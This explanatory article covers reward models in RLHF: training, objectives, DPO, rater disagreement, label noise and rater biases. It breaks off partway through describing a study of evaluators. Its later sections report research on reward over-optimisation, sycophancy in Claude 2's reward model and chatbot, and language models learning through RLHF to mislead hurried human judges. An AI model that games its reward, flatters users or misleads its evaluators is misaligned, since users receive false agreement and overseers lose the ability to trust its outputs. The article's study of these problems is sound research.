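# Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how good they are and where they fail

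## What is a reward model, and how is it trained and used?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, meant to reflect how much people would like that answer. Developers train it on preference data, which are records of which answer a rater chose from two or more responding to the same prompt. They then use its scores in place of human judgement to train a language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output and receives a number, called the reward, for it. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make outputs with high rewards more likely. The system being trained is called the policy, which in RLHF is the language model.

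### Why people do not hand out the rewards themselves

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for everything the policy produces. In a video game, the score can serve as that reward. No simple program can compute whether a summary is faithful or advice is useful, and people can judge these things only slowly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called using human feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead collected a modest number of human judgements, fitted a reward function to them, and had the learning algorithm optimise that function.

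Their policies played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one in three to five seconds on average. Feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions was enough, and about an hour of it taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious formula. The team asked for comparisons rather than grades because people found comparisons easier in some domains. Comparisons were also just as useful for learning people's preferences.

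*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. Raters spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons, and the released dataset holds 64,832 of them. A single reinforcement learning run then took a million episodes, each producing a new summary that needed a reward. That is about fifteen summaries for every comparison in the dataset, which is why language models need a learned score too.

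### The pipeline, step by step

Most later work builds on the version from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They used it to turn GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next piece of text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

A team of about 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This supervised model served as the starting policy, and it answered questions well enough that its samples were worth comparing.

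The researchers then sampled several answers from their models for each of about 33,000 prompts and showed them to raters. In the simplest form of the method, a rater picks one of two answers. To save time, these raters ranked four to nine answers at once. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of answers, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36.

The reward model starts as a language model. The researchers replaced the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next piece of text, with a layer that outputs one number. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, up to 175 billion, because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) still describes the standard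 reward model as a pretrained language model with a single linear layer on top.

The last step is policy optimisation. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's training ran for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight answers per prompt, and the reward model's score stood in for human judgement in every reward. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers, fit a new reward model to them, and repeat the cycle.

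Reinforcement learning from human feedback worked well enough to change the field. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

A rater supplies a choice, and training needs a number. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Then

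$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ squeezes any difference into the range from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' points gives an estimate of who will win.

Suppose the first answer scores 2.0 and the second 1.0. The gap is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will pick the first answer 73% of the time.

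Training compares such predictions with what raters did. With $y_w$ for the answer that the rater chose and $y_l$ for the one that lost, the loss on a single comparison is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. If the rater picks the first answer, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picks the second, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The difference between the two losses always equals the score gap, so confident mistakes are expensive:

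| Score gap | Predicted chance of choosing the higher-scored answer | Loss if the rater agrees | Loss if the rater disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

After each batch of comparisons, the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss. This widens the gap between two responses' scores when the network ranked them as the rater did, and narrows or reverses it when the network did not. The adjustment is stronger when the network and the rater disagree.

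If 73 of 100 raters choose the first of two answers, the average loss is lowest, at 0.58, when the first answer scores 1.0 higher than the second. If the gap is 4.0, the average loss rises to 1.10. A well-fitted gap therefore measures how reliably raters choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. For example, if a long answer contains one glaring typo, nearly all raters might choose a corrected version over the original, which would produce a wide gap for a tiny improvement.

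The formula also implies that raters almost never err when the gap is large, but real people misread or click the wrong button at some steady rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

### Only differences between scores carry meaning

Adding 5 to both scores in the example makes them 7.0 and 6.0, but the gap is still 1.0, the prediction is still 73% and the loss is unchanged. Both sets of scores fit the training data equally well, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

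*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves that adding a constant to a reward model's scores changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so the data provide no basis for comparing scores across prompts. Tax advice that scores 1.0 may be as good as a poem that scores 3.0.

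Changing the scale of the scores, however, changes the model's predictions about raters. Doubling every score widens the gap from 1.0 to 2.0, which raises the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response from 73% to 88%.

### What the policy is trained to maximise

Training the policy for the highest score alone would be a mistake, for reasons that come up below, so the standard objective has two terms:

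$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the supervised starting model. The expected reward is the average score of the policy's answers. Maximising it alone would favour a policy that gives only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The term after the minus sign is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts.

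Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model saw in training.

In practice the algorithm subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score of each answer. Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 and Ouyang and colleagues to 0.02. If an answer is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model, these values reduce its reward by about 0.12 and 0.05 points respectively, which is small compared with a score gap of 1.0.

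The objective has an exact solution, which shows what $\beta$ does:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by the exponential of the score divided by $\beta$, then rescales them with $Z(x)$ so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model produces the two answers from before, with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives the first answer 73% of their combined probability, which is also the share of raters who would choose it. At $\beta = 0.5$ the share is 88%, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is above 99.99%. With a small $\beta$, the ideal policy therefore almost always produces the answer of the two that a mild majority of raters prefer, although a finite training run may not get that far.

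The penalty does not preserve all of the model's earlier abilities. Training lowered InstructGPT's scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. When Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times their usual value, the scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing in some of the original text-prediction training helped more.

The $r$ in this objective is the proxy reward, the score that training optimises in place of what the developers want. Any other score could be used as $r$, including a rubric reward, which a language model computes by checking an answer against written criteria.

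### Two other ways to use the same choices

A developer can use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With n = 16, the chosen answer is on average in about the top 6% of what the policy produces, by the reward model's ranking, but generating 16 answers takes about 16 times as much computation as generating one. Stiennon and colleagues used this method to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. As n increased, selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower level of quality, than selecting by reward model.

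Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes the other way: it keeps the training and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution above and solved it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model only uses differences between answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

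$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss, except that an answer's score is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy orders wrongly. DPO is much simpler to run because it doesn't sample new answers during training. In 2023 experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

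The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) motivates DPO by noting that a badly trained reward model can damage the policy. That concern is fair, but DPO relies on the same raters and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so errors in the raters' choices still reach the policy. DPO has not made reward models redundant either. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge reports that direct methods work better in many cases, but they still list RLHF, best-of-n sampling and the filtering of training data among the current uses of reward models.

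### Three gaps between the score and what people want

A reward model's high score is meant to indicate a good answer, but that inference can fail at three separate points, and fixing one failure may not fix the others.

Raters may not choose what people want. InstructGPT's raters had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each user wanted, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. When they produced training data, their instructions put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness first because this was "what we really care about". Even a reward model that predicted every training choice would therefore have learned different priorities from those used to evaluate the result.

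The learned score may also fail to match the raters' choices. A reward model sees a limited number of comparisons, and it can fit many of them by relying on a spurious feature, such as length or a confident style, that goes with being chosen but does not make an answer better. Researchers usually check for this with pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Guessing gets 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and measured 69.6%, against 72.4% for raters whose other choices were in the training data. Malik and colleagues use a harder variant with one correct answer among four, where guessing gets 25%. Both measures count only the order of the scores, so a reward model can have high accuracy even if the gaps between its scores are far too wide or too narrow.

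A reward model's scores may be reliable on ordinary answers but not on optimised ones. Held-out comparisons usually resemble the training comparisons, which in InstructGPT's case came mostly from the supervised models. Optimisation then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including answers the reward model overrates. If it badly overrates one answer in ten thousand, a test on a few hundred random pairs will probably miss the fault, but a long search for high scores is likely to find it. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised hard against an early reward model, its scores ended up negatively correlated with raters' preferences, an extreme case of over-optimisation. Christiano and colleagues had already found a partial defence in 2017, which was to keep collecting comparisons on the policy's latest behaviour during training, so that raters could mark down overrated behaviour soon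 after it appeared.

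## How often do people agree about which answer is better?

Two people comparing the same pair of answers disagree roughly a quarter of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time, as mentioned above. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports 76% for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, but describes this as people's agreement with the collected preferences rather than agreement between two raters.

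How often people agree depends on the answers as much as on the people. Almost everyone will prefer a correct answer to gibberish, and Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreement fell as the two answers came closer in quality. In HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, both answers come from the same family of models. Its pairs are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, where the answers come from many different models. HH-RLHF's raters could therefore agree less often even if they were just as careful as other raters.

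### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters make the same choice. Some of that agreement would happen even if both were guessing, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which rescales the raw figure:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when raters do no better than chance and 1 when they always agree. With two answers in random order and no ties, $p_e$ is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46 and 76% gives 0.52. If raters can also declare a tie and use all three options equally often, $p_e$ drops to 33% and 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60.

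Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two raters each mark 10% of prompts as harmful at random. They will agree on 82% of prompts, because both will usually say "harmless". Raw agreement of 85% on such a task gives a kappa of only 0.17.

Some datasets collect grades instead of choices. In HelpSteer, a 2024 dataset from NVIDIA, raters scored single answers for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. Two raters who give a 3 and a 4 disagree much less than two who give a 0 and a 4, but plain kappa treats both disagreements alike. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. With the common quadratic weights, a one-point difference on this scale counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point one. A weighted kappa for grades therefore isn't directly comparable to a plain kappa for choices.

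### What 73% agreement implies about a single rater

Agreement between raters is easy to measure, but developers want to know how often a rater is right. Simple arithmetic connects the two if every pair has a better answer and each rater independently picks it with the same probability $p$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.73 - 1}\right) \approx 0.84$$

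So a single rater would be right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, which is about 93%, and a majority of five is right 97% of the time. The equation has a second solution, 0.16, which describes raters who usually pick the worse answer. Agreement can't rule that out, because people who make the same mistakes also agree.

The same arithmetic applies to a reward model's pairwise accuracy. A perfect reward model would match a single rater's choices 84% of the time, since the rater is wrong in the other 16%. That ceiling is higher than the 73% rate at which raters match each other. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model matched held-out raters on 69.6% of comparisons, nearly as often as another rater would have. If its errors were independent of theirs, it picked the better answer about 79% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because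 a model trained on raters' choices will share some of their errors.

None of the assumptions holds exactly. Some disagreement reflects different values, in which case no answer is better for everyone. Pairs also vary in difficulty, and raters can be misled by the same things. The table shows three imaginary groups of raters, all of whom agree with one another 73% of the time:

| How the raters err | One rater is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of very many is right |
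|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair is equally hard and errors are independent | 84% | 93% | Nearly 100% |
| 46% of pairs are obvious and raters toss a coin on the rest | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 10% of pairs mislead every rater and the rest are equally hard | 73% | 82% | 90% |

If raters guess at random on the hard pairs, a majority vote on those pairs is no more accurate than a single rater, so adding raters doesn't help. If a pair misleads everyone, extra raters only confirm the wrong answer. Real data probably mix all three patterns. Uneven difficulty and shared mistakes both lower accuracy for a given level of agreement, so 84% is best read as an upper limit on the average rater's accuracy.

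### Estimates of how many labels are wrong

Public datasets often come with a single label per comparison, which leaves no agreement rate to calculate. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of wrong labels in five datasets with a program instead:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
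|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences, from Reddit replies) | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab is an open-source tool for finding mislabelled data. Usually, a classifier is trained to predict the labels and then run on examples outside its training data, and Cleanlab flags those where the classifier confidently favours a different label. The noise estimate is the fraction of samples flagged, without requiring a person to confirm that their labels are wrong.

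These numbers span an implausible range if they are the error rates of independent raters. Two HelpSteer raters, each with an error rate of 3.58%, would agree on 93% of pairs. Two HH-RLHF raters, each with an error rate of 38.97%, would agree on 52%, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing.

Part of the spread probably comes from how Pan and colleagues set up the problem. They label single answers as good or bad by splitting a score, such as HelpSteer's helpfulness grade, at a threshold. HH-RLHF and SHP contain choices between two answers and no such grade, and the paper does not say how the team turned these choices into labels. Shen and colleagues describe HH-RLHF as one of four datasets with between 30,000 and 200,000 examples each, so the 321,600 samples that Pan and colleagues report for it suggest that they counted the two answers in each pair separately, one as chosen and one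 as rejected. If so, the classifier had to predict whether an answer had won without seeing the other one. A good answer that lost to an excellent one would look mislabelled, and the estimate would be high even if every rater had chosen correctly.

The low estimates also need cautious interpretation, because Cleanlab estimates less noise when labels are easier to predict, even if they are wrong. GPT-4 wrote UltraFeedback's labels, and a classifier can learn its biases as well as its sound judgments. If raters consistently favour long answers, the classifier will learn to predict that long answers win and will flag the exceptions. The 3.58% estimate for HelpSteer is decent evidence that its labels are consistent, but not that they are correct. Pan and colleagues nevertheless use their three low-noise datasets as the ground truth for their experiments.

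HH-RLHF may well be noisier than the other datasets, since Shen and colleagues also suspected this, based on a different kind of evidence. But the 39% figure depends too much on the method to be a reliable count of its mistakes.

### How much random noise a reward model tolerates

Shen and colleagues studied noise by adding it to four datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and LMSYS, which holds votes from a public website where users compare chatbots). They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of comparisons, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data, and tested them on unaltered comparisons.

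They report that performance was largely unaffected until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their best accuracy. The worst result, for a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, was 78.9%.

These percentages make the reward models look better than they are, because guessing already gets 50%. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 95% of that leaves 66.5%, which preserves most of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9% leaves about 55%, which loses about three quarters of that advantage. The models do tolerate noise in most of these experiments, but less well than the headline suggests.

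The Bradley-Terry model explains why the order of the scores survives. If raters would choose the better answer with probability $q$ and someone flips a share $f$ of the labels, the better answer wins in the data with probability

$$q' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2f)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random, the answer that raters prefer still wins most of the time. With 30% of labels flipped, an answer that raters prefer 73% of the time still wins 59% of the time. A reward model with enough data will still score that answer higher, so its pairwise accuracy doesn't fall.

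Flipped labels shrink the gaps between scores. If 30% of labels are flipped, a perfectly fitted reward model's gap of 1.0 shrinks to 0.37 and a gap of 4.0 shrinks to 0.81. No gap can exceed 0.85, because even an answer that everyone prefers loses 30% of its comparisons. Noise therefore makes the model less confident and reduces the difference between a mild preference and an overwhelming one. Policy training uses the size of the scores as well as their order, so with smaller gaps and the same $\beta$, the KL penalty has more influence and the policy changes less.

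Shen and colleagues saw this loss of confidence directly. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities clustered around 50%. This happened sooner for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other datasets, so they suspected that HH-RLHF had more noise to begin with.

When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of UltraFeedback's labels, the reward model's calibration error on RewardBench, the predecessor of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration error is the average distance between a model's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions come true. The model trained on clean labels had been overconfident on RewardBench, and the noise made its predictions less confident. The lower error isn't a reason to use noisy labels, since, as they point out, a model that always predicts the average label has a calibration error of zero and is useless.

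Those were small models by today's standards. Pan and colleagues later flipped 20% of labels and trained small scoring networks on top of frozen language models with up to 72 billion parameters. They measured the squared error of the scores, which also counts errors that don't change which answer ranks higher. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.078 with ordinary training and 0.056 with a method that ignores suspect labels. The gap was about the same with 7 billion parameters (0.087 against 0.066), so flipped labels were still a problem with the larger model.

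### Why random errors average out and shared errors do not

Randomly flipping 30% of labels shrinks the better answer's lead over 50% to two fifths of its size, so detecting that lead takes roughly six times as many comparisons. Many datasets are large enough to make up for this. Shen and colleagues found that reward models needed only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF to reach 95% of their final accuracy, although PKU-SafeRLHF required at least half. Much of reward models' apparent robustness to noise may therefore come from having more data than they need.

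More data helps because random errors nearly cancel over thousands of comparisons. Careless clicks, for example, favour short answers about as often as long ones. More data doesn't remove errors that raters share, because those errors all bias the results in the same direction.

Random and systematic labeling errors can affect a reward model differently even when they are equally common. Suppose that answers admitting uncertainty appear in 10% of comparisons and are always the better answer. If raters misclick at random in 10% of all comparisons, these answers still win 90% of the time, and the reward model learns to score them higher. If raters never misclick but always reject these answers because they dislike hesitation, 10% of the labels are again wrong, but the reward model learns to score these answers lower, and a larger dataset strengthens that effect.

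Pairwise accuracy won't reveal the problem either. If the held-out comparisons come from the same raters, they contain the same mistake, and a reward model that reproduces it is scored as correct. Raters do make errors of this kind, for instance by favouring length or a confident tone, and the label-flipping experiments don't cover them.

### Would the same rater make the same choice again?

Two people may disagree because they have different views, or because neither has a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF too often ignores the second possibility. Their paper, from the machine learning conference ICML, borrows two ideas from the study of opinion surveys and decision-making.

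A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people often gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, people choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate. A reward model can learn something from a constructed preference, such as which considerations a person weighs, but it can't learn anything from a non-attitude.

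To see how common such instability is, the researchers used two datasets in which the same person had judged similar material more than once. In PRISM (2024), people scored chatbots' replies during conversations. In PluriHarms (2026), 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, where 1 means identical, and counted pairs as similar if they reached 0.9 for PRISM or 0.7 for PluriHarms. They called a rater inconsistent on a pair if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of within-rater score differences.

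By this measure, raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%). The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure is uncertain because in an appendix robustness check with the same 0.9 threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. The paper does not explain the difference.

A bigger worry is that ratings of similar material can differ because the material itself differs. In PRISM, the prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the chatbot's replies were identical in only 65. In the other 71, raters may have given different scores because the replies differed, which would not be inconsistent.

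The researchers recognised this and examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model all matched. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average, and one rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Such differences are hard to attribute to anything but inconsistent rating. But the paper does not report how many exact repeats received consistent scores, so the 44 cases show that ratings can be inconsistent without showing how common this is.

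Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as signs of confusion or inattention and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. Their coding rules nearly guarantee this, because the rules depend on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and the researchers had decided that nobody could about a greeting. A rater who was bored the third time, or who had just seen a much better reply, would give the same scores.

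The PluriHarms result rests on only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that four of these pairs differ in meaning, so different scores are reasonable. In one, for example, the first prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 and the second asks the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

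Even those three are not all paraphrases. One prompt asks which degrees are common among senior executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, while the prompt paired with it asks where the chief executive went to college. In the most extreme case, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But the average score also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7, so raters as a group saw one wording as less dangerous. The drop could be a framing effect or reflect a real difference between the prompts, but it isn't the random answering that Converse described.

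These data also differ from those used in ordinary RLHF, because raters in both datasets gave scores, while reward models usually learn from choices between answers to the same prompt. A rater who scores two answers 80 and 60 on Monday, then 50 and 30 on Friday, has lowered both scores by 30 points but would choose the same answer on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier than scoring them, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their argument is stronger for judgements about harm, politics or emotional support.

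### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

According to the paper, removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. This analysis uses a different measure of inconsistency. It divides how much a rater's scores vary across all the prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by how much they vary across random sets of prompts scored by the same rater. A high ratio counts as inconsistent.

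No rater scores the same prompt twice in this calculation. A rater who carefully separates mild from severe prompts about self-harm will have widely varying scores within that theme and so a high ratio, while one who gives every self-harm prompt 100 will have a ratio of zero. The filter may therefore remove discerning raters as well as erratic ones.

This could also help explain why the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues take the difference as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. An equally possible explanation is that people who treat a whole theme as harmful look consistent. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points, although the abstract describes the full 13 points as the shift caused by filtering.

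To count flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, using only the more consistent half of raters flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The paper does not show how 18.6% follows from these counts. The 11 flips suggest that changing the pool of raters alters many close verdicts whichever half remains. Dropping half the raters at random would have been a useful comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

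They suggest showing raters 5% to 8% of their items a second time, at least 20 items later, which would help show how much disagreement comes from raters' own inconsistency. For 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. If raters repeated their own choices only 73% of the time, inconsistency alone could explain all the disagreement between InstructGPT's raters. If they did so 95% of the time, most of that disagreement would have to come from lasting differences between people, such as how they interpret "helpful".

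## What do raters reward by mistake?

To find the mistakes that raters share, researchers check raters' judgements against something more reliable, such as careful fact-checking or the results of running a program.

### Raters trust confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many mistakes raters notice. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some answers cautious and others authoritative. Paid online workers marked the answers for factual errors and other faults. The researchers then carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

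| Tone requested | According to the workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers had the most errors, yet the workers reported the fewest in them. The researchers found about eleven errors in these answers for every one the workers reported, compared with less than two for every one in the cautious answers.

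The researchers' figures come from only about 60 answers per tone, so 24.6% is around 14 errors and 12.5% around 6. The researchers also knew what they hoped to find. The true error rates are therefore uncertain. But the workers' rates come from a larger sample, and it is hard to explain why confident answers would contain a third as many errors as cautious ones. If anything, the workers had less to object to in cautious answers, because these tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims.

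Other workers scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. These scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, though this may be because better answers sound more assertive. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such judgements would get only a weak signal about truth.

Raters also seem to form a general impression and then find faults to match it. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although the mismatch did not make their facts less accurate.

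### Raters favour agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often at the expense of truth. To find its origins, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these labels. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

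Raters were more likely to prefer truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a later analysis of HH-RLHF and two other datasets that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Chosen answers were somewhat more validating than rejected ones on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preference data therefore seem to reward unwarranted agreement in some situations rather than flattery in general.

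Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions, wrote prompts in which a user stated one as fact, and compared answers that convincingly agreed with answers that corrected the user. The reward model used to train the chatbot Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher in 45% of cases. Human raters also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The raters did not hold the false beliefs themselves, but they weren't allowed to look anything up.

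These figures exaggerate how often ordinary training goes wrong. The researchers picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 samples by taking the one that another reward model scored highest, so it was unusually persuasive. The bare corrections also gave no details, so part of the 95% may reflect a preference for fuller answers.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model didn't always increase sycophancy. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary answers, the chosen answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, the model more often repeated mistakes about who wrote a poem and tailored its feedback to whether the user liked a text. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences are probably only one cause of its sycophancy.

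### Hurried raters approve convincing errors

Training can also make wrong answers harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged answers from language models before and after the models were trained with RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. The researchers already had the correct answer to each question and a full set of tests for each program.

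The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), too long to read properly in three minutes, so the readers had to rely partly on the model's argument.

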